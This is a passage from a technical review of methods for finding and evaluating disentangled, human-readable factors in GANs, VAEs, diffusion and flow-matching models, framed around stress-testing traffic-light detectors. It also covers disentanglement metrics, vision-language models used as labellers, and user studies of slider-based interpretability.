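Disentanglement here measures modularity, completeness measures compactness, and informativeness, the accuracy of the predictions, measures explicitness.

The score for S fell from 0.75 to 0.63 in a second test, in which Wu and colleagues gave each layer its own random w. W+, the space of these layer-by-layer codes, scored 0.54. The change made the faces somewhat less natural and left 25 usable attributes. Both tests measure prediction of a classifier's output on extreme cases, not the effect of changing a channel on an image, and neither gives a figure for traffic lights.

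### Directions that need no labels

A *direction* is a list of numbers to add to a code. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found directions in W with principal component analysis. This standard method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the one at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They sampled many seeds, computed the w for each, and stored the components as the columns of a matrix V. An edit is then

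w′ = w + Vx,

where x holds one slider setting per component, and all settings start at zero. For BigGAN, a generator without a W space, they analysed the output of an early layer and used regression to find the matching directions in z.

In all the models examined, only the first 20 or so components changed viewpoint or large-scale geometry, and the first 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance. This gives an inspector a reasonable place to stop. But the method ranks directions by how much w varies along them, and a highly ranked direction need not match a single attribute. On faces, for example, the second component mixed head rotation with gender.

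Härkönen and colleagues could often make such a direction change fewer attributes at once by applying it to only some of the 18 layer inputs, numbered 0 to 17. Applied to layers 0 to 2, the second component rotated the head and changed little else. Another component changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but applying it only to layers 5 to 17 changed mainly the lighting. A control for hair colour used layers 7 and 8.

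Restricting the layers did not remove every correlation the generator had learned from its training images. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while making it more like a family car put it in woods or on city streets. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some combinations were unavailable, so the control for wrinkles had no significant effect on a child's face. The training images also limit which controls exist. Härkönen and colleagues found no direction that moved a face sideways, because the face was aligned in the frame in every training photograph. A generator trained on crops centred on the traffic light would probably also lack a control for the light's position.

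Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, instead searched for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They kept the generator G fixed and trained a matrix A, whose K columns are the directions, together with a second network called the reconstructor. In each training step, the program

1. draws a code z, a direction k and a step size ε between −6 and 6, avoiding steps smaller than 0.5;
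2. generates two images, G(z) and G(z + εaₖ), where aₖ is column k of A;
3. has the reconstructor estimate k and ε from the two images;
4. adjusts A and the reconstructor to reduce the classification error for k plus 0.25 times the absolute error in ε.

If two directions both change brightness and hue, the reconstructor confuses them, so training makes them more distinct. The term for ε prevents a degenerate solution in which a direction turns every image into the same picture. That picture would be easy to recognise, but it would not show how large the step was.

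Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then judged whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed one easily understood factor. The table gives the average share of directions that passed.

| Training images | Random directions | Single numbers in z | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
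| Photographs of faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The method clearly helped with digits and drawings, but on photographs it beat the better of the two simple alternatives by only 0.01 and 0.03. Even a perfect reconstructor would not guarantee separate attributes, because a direction that both darkens a scene and adds glare can be as recognisable as one that only darkens it.

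The search is more useful for finding controls nobody had requested. In BigGAN, Voynov and Babenko found a direction that turned the background white while leaving the object unchanged. They used it to make masks outlining the objects in generated images, then trained a network on those images and masks to find the main object in real photographs. The network's average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, competitive with other methods that used the same labels. A tester could use such a direction to check whether a detector depends on the background.

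For BigGAN, the judges accepted 5 directions from a set of 15 and 83 from a set of 120. When the set is small, the reconstructor can tell the directions apart even if each one changes several attributes. Large sets often contain duplicates.

### Fitting a control to a known attribute

A tester who already has an attribute in mind can use labels instead of the search. A classifier labels many generated images, and the program finds the flat boundary in W that best separates the codes of images with the attribute from those without it. The edit moves w at right angles to this boundary. InterFaceGAN works this way and, according to Wu and colleagues, needs about 10,000 images on each side.

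Wu and colleagues' own method finds single style channels from 10 to 30 positive examples. For each channel, it measures how far every example is from the average over all generated images, in standard deviations. If these differences have mean μ and standard deviation σ over the examples, the channel's relevance is

θ = |μ| / σ.

Suppose a tester picks 20 generated street scenes at dusk. A channel whose values in these scenes average 2 standard deviations above normal, with a spread of 0.5, has θ = 4. One that averages 1 with a spread of 1 has θ = 1, so the first is the better candidate for a dusk control. If all 20 scenes also contain headlight glare, a glare channel may rank just as high. Choosing scenes so that only half contain glare raises that channel's spread and lowers its θ.

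With 1,000 examples per attribute, Wu and colleagues found at least one single-channel control for 16 of 26 face attributes, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute. The other ten, including "young" and "chubby", had no single-channel control, probably because each involves several visible changes. The same may be true of many attributes that interest a tester, such as night, which changes the sky, the shadows and the street lamps.

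Knowing which part of the image a channel affects also helps. Wu and colleagues calculated how a small change in each channel affects each pixel and compared the result with regions marked by a segmentation network, such as hair or mouth. They called a channel local if its strongest overlap was with the same region in most of 1,000 images. By this test, 31 per cent of the channels outside the colour layers were local for faces, 15 per cent for cars and 8 per cent for bedrooms. Local channels may also be scarce for street scenes, which, like bedrooms, contain many objects in changing positions. When they restricted the search to the relevant region, 20 examples were enough to put a correct channel among the top five more than 92 per cent of the time for the three attributes they tried.

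Wu and colleagues then compared the three kinds of control on gender, grey hair and lipstick, making equally large changes to the target attribute. At every strength, the single style channel changed other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did. Adding grey hair with InterFaceGAN also added wrinkles, and adding lipstick with GANSpace also changed the lightness of the face. The comparison covers only three attributes of centred portraits, but the result agrees with the scores for S.

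### Encoding a real photograph

These controls act on codes, but a GAN has no encoder to produce a code for a photograph. The program can instead adjust a starting code until the generated image resembles the photograph, a process called *inversion*. Wu and colleagues tried this in W, W+ and S. The reconstructions were closest in S and worst in W, but edits looked most natural in W and least natural in S. S has more freedom to match the photograph's details, so the search can end at codes unlike those of ordinary generated images.

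As a compromise, they trained an encoder on real faces at 128 × 128 and started from its output, which cut the adjustment from a few thousand rounds to 50. In their examples, this removed most of the encoder's artefacts and the edits still looked natural. Summarising 3,000 street photographs requires either such an encoder or thousands of separate searches. A tester who only needs new images can skip inversion and start from random seeds.

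### Factors for diffusion and flow-matching models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. Flow matching learns a path from noise to image instead. The program draws a noise sample x₀ and a training image x₁, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁.

The network then predicts the velocity x₁ − x₀ from xₜ and t. For a single pixel with x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 3, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0 and the velocity is 4. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the time brings the pixel to 3. Many pairs of x₀ and x₁ can produce the same mixture, so the network learns their average velocity. To generate a new image, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity to t = 1.

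Neither kind of model contains a short list of readable numbers. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a list. Its encoder turns an image into 20 numbers, and a separate small network expands each number into a *token*, a list of 16 numbers that the generator can use. At each location in the image, the generator weights every token through a mechanism called cross-attention and uses the weighted mixture to predict the velocity there.

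This alone does not prevent two tokens from recording the same thing, so Chi and colleagues divide the final velocity among the tokens. At each location, token i receives a share aᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. Each pair of tokens then incurs a penalty equal to the squared cosine of the angle between their parts of the velocity. The penalty is 1 if each token takes half of the velocity everywhere, and 0 if one takes all of it in the left half of the image and the other takes all of it in the right half.

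Because the shares cannot be negative, the penalty is zero only when no two tokens have a share in the same location. This suits the colour of a wall and the shape of an object in front of it, but not brightness, which changes the whole image. A brightness token can still affect every location through cross-attention, because the division happens after the velocity is computed, but the penalty does not encourage this. On the MPI3D-toy benchmark, removing the penalty lowered the disentanglement score from 0.710 to 0.637, and replacing cross-attention with a simpler way of supplying the tokens lowered it to 0.440, so most of the separation seems to come from cross-attention.

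*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) separates attributes by mixing codes. The method encodes two images as K vectors each, then builds a new code by taking the vector at each position from one image or the other. A face assembled this way has exactly one nose vector. Training adds two requirements to ordinary reconstruction. First, the image generated from the mixed code must be likely under a separate diffusion model trained on the same data. Second, when that image is encoded again, the result must be closer to the mixed code than to the codes of other images. This stops the generator from producing a realistic image that ignores the mixture.

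On a dataset of coloured rooms, the disentanglement score was 0.175 with reconstruction alone, 0.224 with the realism requirement, 0.597 with the consistency requirement and 0.887 with both. The approach assumes that every combination of attributes is possible, which is weaker than assuming that they are independent, so dark scenes without glare can be rare as long as they exist. But a diffusion model trained on few such scenes may assign them low probability, which would make it harder to separate darkness from glare.

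The two papers give the same scores for several older methods, so their results are roughly comparable. DisDiff and EncDiff below are earlier diffusion methods.

| Method | Rendered cars | Coloured rooms | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.140 | 0.613 | 0.237 |
| GANSpace | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.229 |
| DisDiff | 0.232 | 0.723 | 0.337 |
| EncDiff | 0.279 | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| Jung and colleagues | 0.365 | 0.837 | 0.458 |
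| Chi and colleagues | 0.487 | 0.977 | 0.710 |

These are small images with a few known factors, so the 0.977 for coloured rooms is not comparable with StyleSpace's 0.75 for faces. On photographs of celebrities, Chi and colleagues report a Fréchet inception distance of 7.8, compared with 12.1 for the best diffusion method they tested and 96.3 for FactorVAE. This distance measures how far generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better. Their score for matching face attributes was 0.913, against 0.905 for the same diffusion method, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

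The user still has to choose the number of tokens. On MPI3D-toy, which has seven factors, the disentanglement score rose from 0.282 with five tokens to 0.649 with ten and 0.757 with thirty. But completeness fell from 0.609 with ten tokens to 0.573 with thirty, a sign that some attributes had spread over more tokens. Details that the tokens don't capture come from the starting noise, so a redrawn street photograph may differ from the original in ways the tester didn't intend.

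### Attributes of separate objects

A single list of factors per image works poorly if the image contains several traffic lights, because "lamp colour" then has several values. *Slot* methods give each object its own vector, called a slot. The slots compete for regions of the image, so each region belongs mainly to one slot.

Jung and colleagues handle objects by changing the mixing rule. Since a scene can contain any set of objects, the new code may take any K vectors from the two images, whatever their positions. The rule has to suit the factors being separated. On images of coloured rooms, using the object rule lowered the disentanglement score from 0.887 to 0.127. They also reserved one vector for the style of the whole picture and applied the object rule to the rest. On scenes of simple solids in four artistic styles, exchanging the style vector gave the intended style 96.5 per cent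 of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for the best object-based method. Accuracy in reading object shapes from the code was slightly lower, at 83.6 per cent against 85.0.

Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, go one level further and split each slot into *blocks*, one per attribute. They assume that a slot is a sum,

slot = f₁(c₁) + … + f_M(c_M) + b,

where c₁ might be the block for colour and c₂ the one for shape. If this holds, changing red to blue adds the same vector to the slot of any object. Gandhi and colleagues checked this by computing the vector from two different pairs of objects. On a simple dataset of rendered solids, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.66, against 0.22 for vectors that belonged to different changes. On more realistic rendered scenes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.10, so the sum is a much rougher description there.

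They also prove that the blocks are unique up to their order and a constant shift, provided the slots are already known. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues because the proof assumes that attribute values form clusters, such as red, blue and green, and that the functions f are piecewise linear (with constants). It also assumes that no attribute has as many clusters as the product of two other attributes' cluster counts. With two sizes, three shapes and six colours, a block that combined size and shape could be mistaken for colour.

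Blocks could let a tester turn one traffic light green and leave the others red. But Gandhi and colleagues say their model does not explicitly represent background, lighting or style, so it has no control for changing a scene to dusk.

### Editing by text instruction

Generators trained on captioned images make it much quicker to change an attribute. The tester supplies a photograph and an instruction such as "the same street at night", and the model redraws the picture. The tester doesn't need a generator trained on street scenes or have to search for directions, and the instruction already names the attribute.

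The main limitation of text instructions is that they can change only attributes someone has thought to name. Voynov and Babenko make the same objection to fitting directions to labels, which finds only attributes the researcher expects. A researcher is unlikely to request a test of reflections on the lamp housing before suspecting that they matter, but traversing unnamed factors might reveal them. Text instructions also don't measure attributes in existing photographs, so they can't show that dusk is rare in the dataset.

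Text edits may change more than the instruction mentions. If captions with the word "night" usually belong to photographs with wet roads and headlights, the redrawn street may gain both, much as making a car sportier also put it on an open road in Härkönen and colleagues' work. Text also gives coarser control, because "slightly darker" has no fixed size, whereas a factor can darken a scene in twenty equal steps until the detector fails.

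The two approaches work well together. Factors can suggest which attributes to test, and text can then produce those attributes in photographs that the generator cannot encode. With either approach, someone has to check what else changed in the image.

### Choosing a route

Image quality and the resources required depend heavily on what is already available. The GAN methods need few resources if a generator for the right kind of image exists, but many if the tester has to train one. The judgements about how well the methods separate attributes are based mostly on images of faces and rendered objects.

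| Route | Image quality | Separation | Data needed | Cost | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with a penalty | Often blurred | Varies with settings and random start | Unlabelled images; some labels help | One fairly small training run | Encoded directly |
| Principal components of W | Sharp | Often mixed; restricting layers helps | No labels, but a person must name the sliders | One quick calculation, then inspection | Needs inversion |
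| Learned directions | That of the generator | Little better than simple alternatives on photographs | No labels, but a person must name the directions | 100,000 to 200,000 training steps | Needs inversion |
| Directions fitted to labels | Sharp | Other attributes may change | About 20,000 labelled images, which a classifier can supply | One simple classifier per attribute | Needs inversion |
| Single style channels | Sharp for small changes | Best of the GAN controls compared on faces | 10 to 30 examples per attribute | A ranking of channels, then inspection | Needs inversion, with a risk of artefacts |
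| Diffusion or flow matching with factors | Sharp on faces | Highest scores on rendered images | Unlabelled images | Training an encoder and a generator; several steps per image | Encoded directly, though details may change |
| Slots and blocks | Depends on the decoder | Good for objects; no lighting or background | Unlabelled images | Training in two phases | Encoded directly, but tested mainly on rendered scenes |
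| Text instruction | Sharp | Edits may spill over | A named attribute | One run of a large model per edit | Accepted as input, but without factor values |

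## Checking that each factor is one attribute and that people can read it

Most of these methods produce factors that are numbered but not named. Before treating factor 3 as "brightness", the tester needs evidence that it changes with brightness, that it changes with little else, and that other people see the same thing in the images. Scores can settle the first two points if the true attributes of every image are known, but the third requires an experiment with people.

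### Three scores for images with known attributes

Kim and Mnih introduced the *FactorVAE score* along with the FactorVAE model. A factor that changes only with brightness should stay constant whenever brightness does, and the score measures how reliably this happens.

1. A graphics program draws a batch of images with the same brightness and random values for every other attribute.
2. The encoder computes the factors of each image. A script divides each factor by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, which makes the factors comparable, and ignores any that hardly vary.
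3. The script notes which factor varied least within the batch.
4. After many batches for each attribute, the script matches every factor with the attribute that most often stayed fixed when that factor varied least. The score is the share of batches for which this match is correct.

Guessing gives about 1/K for K equally common attributes, so 0.33 is a very poor score for a dataset with three attributes.

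Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the *mutual information gap*, or MIG, with β-TCVAE. It compares how much the different factors reveal about the same attribute. Let I(zⱼ; yₖ) be the mutual information between factor j and attribute k. Let H(yₖ) be the entropy of the attribute, the amount of information needed to specify it completely. The gap for attribute k is

MIGₖ = (largest I(zⱼ; yₖ) − second-largest I(zⱼ; yₖ)) / H(yₖ),

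and the score is the average over all attributes. Suppose a dataset has four equally common levels of brightness, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the best factor carries 1.6 bits about brightness and the next best carries 0.4, the gap is 1.2/2 = 0.6.

The *DCI scores* of Eastwood and Williams are disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which the StyleSpace comparison used. To compute them, one trains a predictor for each attribute, often a set of decision trees, with all the factors as input. The predictor also yields an importance Rᵢⱼ, which measures how much factor i contributed to predicting attribute j. The shares of factor i's importance are Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ, and its disentanglement is

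Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

With K attributes, taking the logarithm to base K keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here is the calculation for two factors and two attributes:

| | Brightness | Hue | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Factor 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.06 | 0.35 | |

For factor 1, the two terms are 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = −0.137 and 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.332, so D₁ = 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.53. Factor 2 is equally important for both attributes, so it scores 0. The overall score weights each factor by its total importance. Each row adds up to 1, so the weights are equal and the overall score is 0.27. If the importances of factor 2 were 0.05 and 0.05 instead, it would count for a tenth as much as factor 1, and the overall score would rise to 0.48.

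Completeness applies the same formula to each column, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. Factor 1 has 64 per cent of the importance for predicting brightness and factor 2 has 36 per cent, which gives brightness a completeness of 0.06. Informativeness is the predictors' accuracy on images not used to train them.

A factor with nine tenths of its importance on brightness scores only 0.53, though a tester might be quite happy with it. The table of importances is easier to interpret and should accompany the average, because an average of 0.27 could also come from two mediocre factors.

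### Why the scores disagree

The three scores penalise different faults. The table gives their values for three imperfect codes for brightness b and hue h, which are independent and each have variance 1. These values assume large batches, importances equal to shares of variance, and about ten levels per attribute for the MIG.

| Code | FactorVAE score | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
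| z₁ = 0.9b + 0.44h, z₂ = 0.44b − 0.9h | 1 | about 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One factor stores both b and h, the other is noise | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two factors copy b, a third copies h | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |

In the first code, fixing brightness leaves z₁ with a variance of 0.19 and z₂ with 0.81. The script picks z₁ every time, so the FactorVAE score is perfect even though moving z₁ also changes the hue. In the second code, no other factor carries information about brightness or hue, so the MIG is perfect for a factor that completely mixes the two. In the third code, a redundant copy halves the MIG but leaves disentanglement unchanged, which explains how extra tokens could raise disentanglement and lower completeness in the flow-matching experiments. Storing a rotation angle as a sine and a cosine would lower the MIG in the same way.

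Chi and colleagues' results on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, show such disagreements. The FactorVAE model had a FactorVAE score of 0.906 but a disentanglement of only 0.161. EncDiff had the lowest FactorVAE score of the eleven methods compared, 0.773, but the third-highest disentanglement. Cars3D has only three attributes, so picking the right one is fairly easy, even with a code that mixes them to some extent. On MPI3D-toy, which has seven attributes, the FactorVAE model scored 0.152, barely above the 0.14 expected from guessing.

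Disentanglement is the most useful of these numbers for a tester, because a factor that mixes attributes makes it hard to tell which one caused an error, while redundant copies of an attribute mostly just take extra time. Completeness becomes important when the tester generates images, since all copies of an attribute then have to change together.

All three scores describe the encoder. A tester who generates images must also check the generator, which may respond to a factor in ways the encoder's output doesn't reveal. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test in its benchmark of models for video, audio and time series. The test keeps the part of the code that belongs to one attribute, replaces the rest at random, decodes the result and runs a classifier on it. Ideally, the classifier always recognises the attribute that was kept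 and does no better than chance on the others.

Their summary score for this swap test is hard to interpret on its own. On videos of simple shapes, a VAE scored 0.60 although its disentanglement was 0.00. Barami and colleagues explain that the many terms for replaced attributes outweigh the few for kept ones, and that the summary score is biased upwards. The accuracy for each attribute, kept or replaced, is a better guide.

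### Substitutes for true attributes in photographs

All these calculations need each image's true attributes. Shapes3D, the dataset of coloured rooms, has 480,000 images, one for every combination of six attributes: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. It can therefore supply the batches that the FactorVAE score needs, in which one attribute stays fixed and the others vary randomly. Nobody can collect a thousand street photographs with exactly the same brightness and everything else random. MIG and DCI don't need such batches, but they still need labels that street photographs usually lack.

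The simplest substitute is to label some photographs by hand and compute DCI on them, but the predictors need enough examples. Chi and colleagues trained decision trees to predict attributes from their factors, using different numbers of labels. On Shapes3D, trees trained with 1,000 labels reached 99.4 per cent of the accuracy of trees trained with 10,000, and those trained with 100 reached 89.0 per cent. On MPI3D-toy, the corresponding figures were 89.9 and 75.9 per cent. DCI scores from 100 photographs will therefore tend to underestimate informativeness, and the importances will probably be unreliable too. Repeating the calculation on random subsets of the labelled photographs shows how much the scores and importances vary.

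The choice of labelled photographs matters as much as their number. If nearly every dark photograph in the set has headlight glare, a factor that follows only glare predicts darkness well and can receive much of the importance for predicting it. The labelled set therefore needs rare combinations, such as dark photographs without glare, as much as the training set does.

Attribute classifiers can extend a limited set of labels to thousands of real or generated images, but they are prone to shortcuts. A classifier trained on street photographs might detect night from headlights. If a factor adds glare without darkening the scene, the classifier will label the image as night, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the factor controls darkness. Ordinary classification errors also lower the scores. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, even a generator that always keeps the attribute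 will score only about 90 per cent.

Some photograph collections, such as the celebrity photographs in CelebA, already have labels for many attributes. Chi and colleagues used the total AUROC difference, or TAD, on CelebA. The AUROC of a factor for glasses is the probability that a random face with glasses has a higher value than a random face without them, so 0.5 means no relation. For each attribute, the TAD takes the difference between the two highest AUROCs of any factors, then adds up these differences. If the two highest are 0.95 and 0.60 for glasses, the difference is 0.35. Chi and colleagues' score of 0.913 for matching face attributes was a TAD, compared with 0.137 for FactorVAE and 0.638 for EncDiff. Like the MIG, the TAD does not penalise a factor for following two attributes. It also depends on how many attributes are included, because it is a total.

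### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can label an attribute without training on it first. Barami and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to find attributes as well as to label them:

1. GPT-4o compares many pairs of clips and lists what differs, such as hair colour.
2. A language model groups similar answers into attributes. A threshold set by the user drops the rare ones, for example those that differ in fewer than 10 per cent of pairs.
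3. GPT-4o proposes a list of values for each attribute.
4. It picks one value per attribute for every clip.

To judge a generator, GPT-4o repeats the last step on generated clips in place of a classifier.

On VoxCelebOne, a collection of videos of people talking, this procedure found six attributes, including hair colour, background and lighting. Barami and colleagues added five of their own, such as glasses, and labelled 100 samples by hand. GPT-4o's labels matched the hand labels for sex in all 100 samples, for glasses in 99 per cent and for background in 92 per cent, but for lighting in only 72 per cent, for age group in 65 per cent and for shirt colour in 63 per cent. The figure for lighting has a margin of error of about 9 points.

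Barami and colleagues attribute the low figures for lighting and shirt colour to visual ambiguity, which affects people too. The list of values may also have contributed. GPT-4o had to choose between bright, dark, dim, warm, cool, natural and artificial lighting, but a room can be bright, warm and artificially lit at once. Separate questions about brightness and colour would avoid this. Lighting is one of the most important attributes to get right when testing traffic-light detectors, so it is worth trying the wording on labelled photographs first.

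Barami and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could replace true labels in scoring six models on two synthetic video datasets. They ranked the models by the average of the swap score and the three DCI scores, and describe the agreement between the two rankings as almost perfect. In their published figures, the two rankings are identical on Sprites, a set of animated cartoon characters. On the coloured rooms, the two best models keep their places but the SKD model rises from fifth to third, giving a rank correlation of 0.83.

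The scores themselves changed far more. These are the disentanglement scores of three of the models:

| Dataset and model | True labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sprites, SSM-SKD (best model) | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Coloured rooms, SSM-SKD (best model) | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Coloured rooms, VAE | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Coloured rooms, SKD | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Wrong labels usually lower a good code's score because no factor can predict them cleanly. SKD's score rose, however, so doubling every score would not correct for the judge's errors. A vision-language model can help to choose between several trained models, but a pass mark from work with true labels does not apply to scores based on the model's labels. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, and a hundred hand-labelled images are enough for a rough comparison.

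It is less clear how well such a judge works on generated photographs. When Barami and colleagues trained their best model on VoxCelebOne, its output was blurry, and changing a person's sex also changed the background. GPT-4o had labelled real videos and simple rendered ones, whereas a tester needs it to label images that look real but may contain faults. The judge can also miss changes because its list of attributes is fixed. If a brightness factor also turns a red lamp slightly orange, the judge is not asked about the change unless lamp colour is on the list. Asking the open question from step 1, "What differs between these two images?", could catch some of these cases.

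### Rebuilding an image with sliders

A code can do well on all these scores and still confuse the person who has to use it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this by asking participants to make one image match another. The same generator had made both images from different codes. Participants adjusted the first image with one slider for each factor, and the image changed as they moved the sliders. Codes with a discrete factor also had buttons.

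The screen showed how well the images agreed, as a percentage of the pixels active in either image. For simple shapes and curves, a problem counted as solved at 90 per cent agreement, and participants could skip it after 30 seconds. For handwritten digits, the limits were 75 per cent and 45 seconds. Ross and colleagues recorded every movement, the remaining error over time and how difficult people found the task. They expected participants who knew which slider rotated the object to set it in one go, and those who didn't to try the sliders one after another.

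To check whether the task measures readability, the researchers tried it on models whose readability was hardly in doubt. They used two datasets with five attributes each: dSprites, which contains flat shapes, and Sinelines, which contains curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. One generator had the true attributes as its sliders, an ordinary autoencoder had five factors with no pressure to separate them, and a VAE came in between. Fifteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, did five problems with each of the three models on dSprites, and another fifteen did the same on Sinelines.

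| Dataset | Model | Disentanglement (DCI) | MIG | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True attributes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True attributes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

Participants solved more problems with higher-scoring codes. The differences between the autoencoder and the true attributes remained significant after Ross and colleagues corrected for the 435 tests they ran, but those involving the VAE were only marginally significant. Participants failed to solve a quarter of the dSprites problems even with perfectly separate attributes, so a result of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without results for a good and a bad code on the same images.

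The two VAEs had the same average disentanglement score, 0.40, but people rated the one for dSprites 6.2 out of 7 for difficulty and the one for Sinelines 4.1. A student who tried the dSprites model while thinking aloud found that two of its sliders moved the object diagonally. This VAE had separated position from shape but mixed horizontal and vertical movement. On Sinelines, another student soon found one slider for the slope of the curve and one for its height, so that model gave people at least two attributes they could use immediately.

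### A row of images can mislead

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test on 60 other workers. Participants judged whether one factor of an image was low, medium or high, using either traversals or groups of example images for each level as a guide. This test did not reliably distinguish the models. On Sinelines with example images, participants gave 81 per cent correct answers with the autoencoder and 65 per cent with the true attributes.

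Participants' comments suggest why. They compared the image with the examples and chose the most similar group, without working out what the factor did. The autoencoder's low and high examples were not very diverse, so matching them was sometimes trivial. Some true attributes were hard to judge from still pictures. For example, a rotation near 0 looks almost the same as one near 2π, and a change of frequency is hard to see in a wave with a tiny amplitude.

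People also struggled to judge an object's horizontal position from a row of images, because the object moved in the same direction as the row. They judged its vertical position almost perfectly. A traversal is still a quick way to spot factors that do nothing or change everything. A slider is better for deciding what a factor means, because the change happens in one place and people can combine it with changes to other factors.

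### From sliders to names

Ross and colleagues then turned to handwritten digits, for which nobody has a list of true attributes. They compared five models, each with five factors and 15 new workers. The workers solved 38 per cent of problems with the autoencoder, 40 with the VAE, 51 with InfoGAN (a GAN that tries to learn readable factors), 62 with β-TCVAE and 73 with a β-TCVAE that had digit labels. The last model had buttons for choosing the digit, and its other factors controlled only the digit's style.

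The measured gap between the best and worst models is probably smaller than the real one. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven problems, partly because some people had overlooked the buttons and others had given up. With ten factors, this left 88 per cent of the participants who used the labelled model and 42 per cent of those who used the autoencoder. Among those who remained, the median participant solved six of the seven problems with the labelled model and one with the ten-factor autoencoder.

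Ten students did the same task with three of the models while thinking aloud, and could write a name next to each slider. These are some of the names from the five students who used five-factor models:

| Model | Factor | Names |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE with labels | 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
| β-TCVAE with labels | 4 | "thickness", "Wide", "width", "horiz thickness somewhat" |
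| β-TCVAE | 5 | "ccw", "6-7", "7-6?" |
| Autoencoder | 3 | "rotate" |

Different people independently recognised a rotation in the labelled model. In plain β-TCVAE, two of them saw the fifth factor turn a 6 into a 7, so it mixed style with the digit. On average, only 20 per cent of students could name a given factor of the autoencoder.

On a five-point scale, students rated their understanding of the factors at an average of 3.6 for the labelled model and 1.4 for the autoencoder. With ten factors, the labelled model's average fell to 2.4, and nobody claimed to understand it completely. One student knew what certain factors did but could not put it into words, and compared the task to a matching game with no agreed word for what you mean. A factor can therefore be usable without a name. Names can also be misleading. The mismatch between users' concepts and a model's factors comes up again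 with Drava, a tool for browsing datasets.

The number of solved problems is also imperfect evidence of understanding, because students who could make no sense of the sliders could still solve problems by moving one at a time until the agreement stopped rising. One student said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. This kind of search is easier when the generator can produce only a small range of images, and β-TCVAE's poor reconstructions suggest that it had the smallest range. However, people solved more problems with the labelled model than with plain β-TCVAE, even though the labelled model reconstructed digits better, so range alone cannot explain the results.

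Street photographs would need a different measure from the agreement percentage. Eight of the ten students complained that the percentage did not match their sense of similarity, even for black-and-white digits. In a 64 × 64 photograph, a 3 × 3 pixel lamp covers 0.2 per cent of the image, so a participant could reach 90 per cent agreement even with the lamp in the wrong colour. A better target would set limits for each attribute, such as the same lamp colour and a brightness within 5 per cent. Ross and colleagues also warn that dozens of sliders may overwhelm people, which is another reason to remove inactive factors first.

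### Moving through a map of images

In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) asked whether a generative latent space helps people understand a separate classifier. Their tool, LAPEX, shows images as points on a map, coloured by the classifier's predictions. A VAE can generate an image for any empty spot on the map, and a slider morphs one selected image into another while the classifier's prediction updates.

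The study compared LAPEX with a static map made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together but cannot generate new ones. Sixteen computer scientists used both tools, half of them starting with LAPEX. They viewed handwritten digits with one tool and small greyscale pictures of clothes with the other.

In one task, participants explained how an image would need to change for the classifier to assign it to another class. They averaged 63 per cent with the static map and 90 per cent with LAPEX. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 52 points, and Vanbrabant and colleagues call the comparison underpowered. The tools did not differ significantly when people had to find the boundary between two classes or rank pairs of classes by similarity. On the boundary task, people who had used LAPEX first were more confident with the static map, which has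 tidier clusters. Vanbrabant and colleagues warn that tidy clusters can cause overconfidence.

Another task showed that generated images can increase people's trust in a classifier where there are no real images, a risk for any tester who generates them. Participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region had no real images. When LAPEX filled it with generated images and confident predictions, nine of the sixteen participants ranked this region higher than before. Five now preferred it to a region where real images of different classes overlapped, and four preferred it to a region with real images of a single class. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each one is from the nearest real image.

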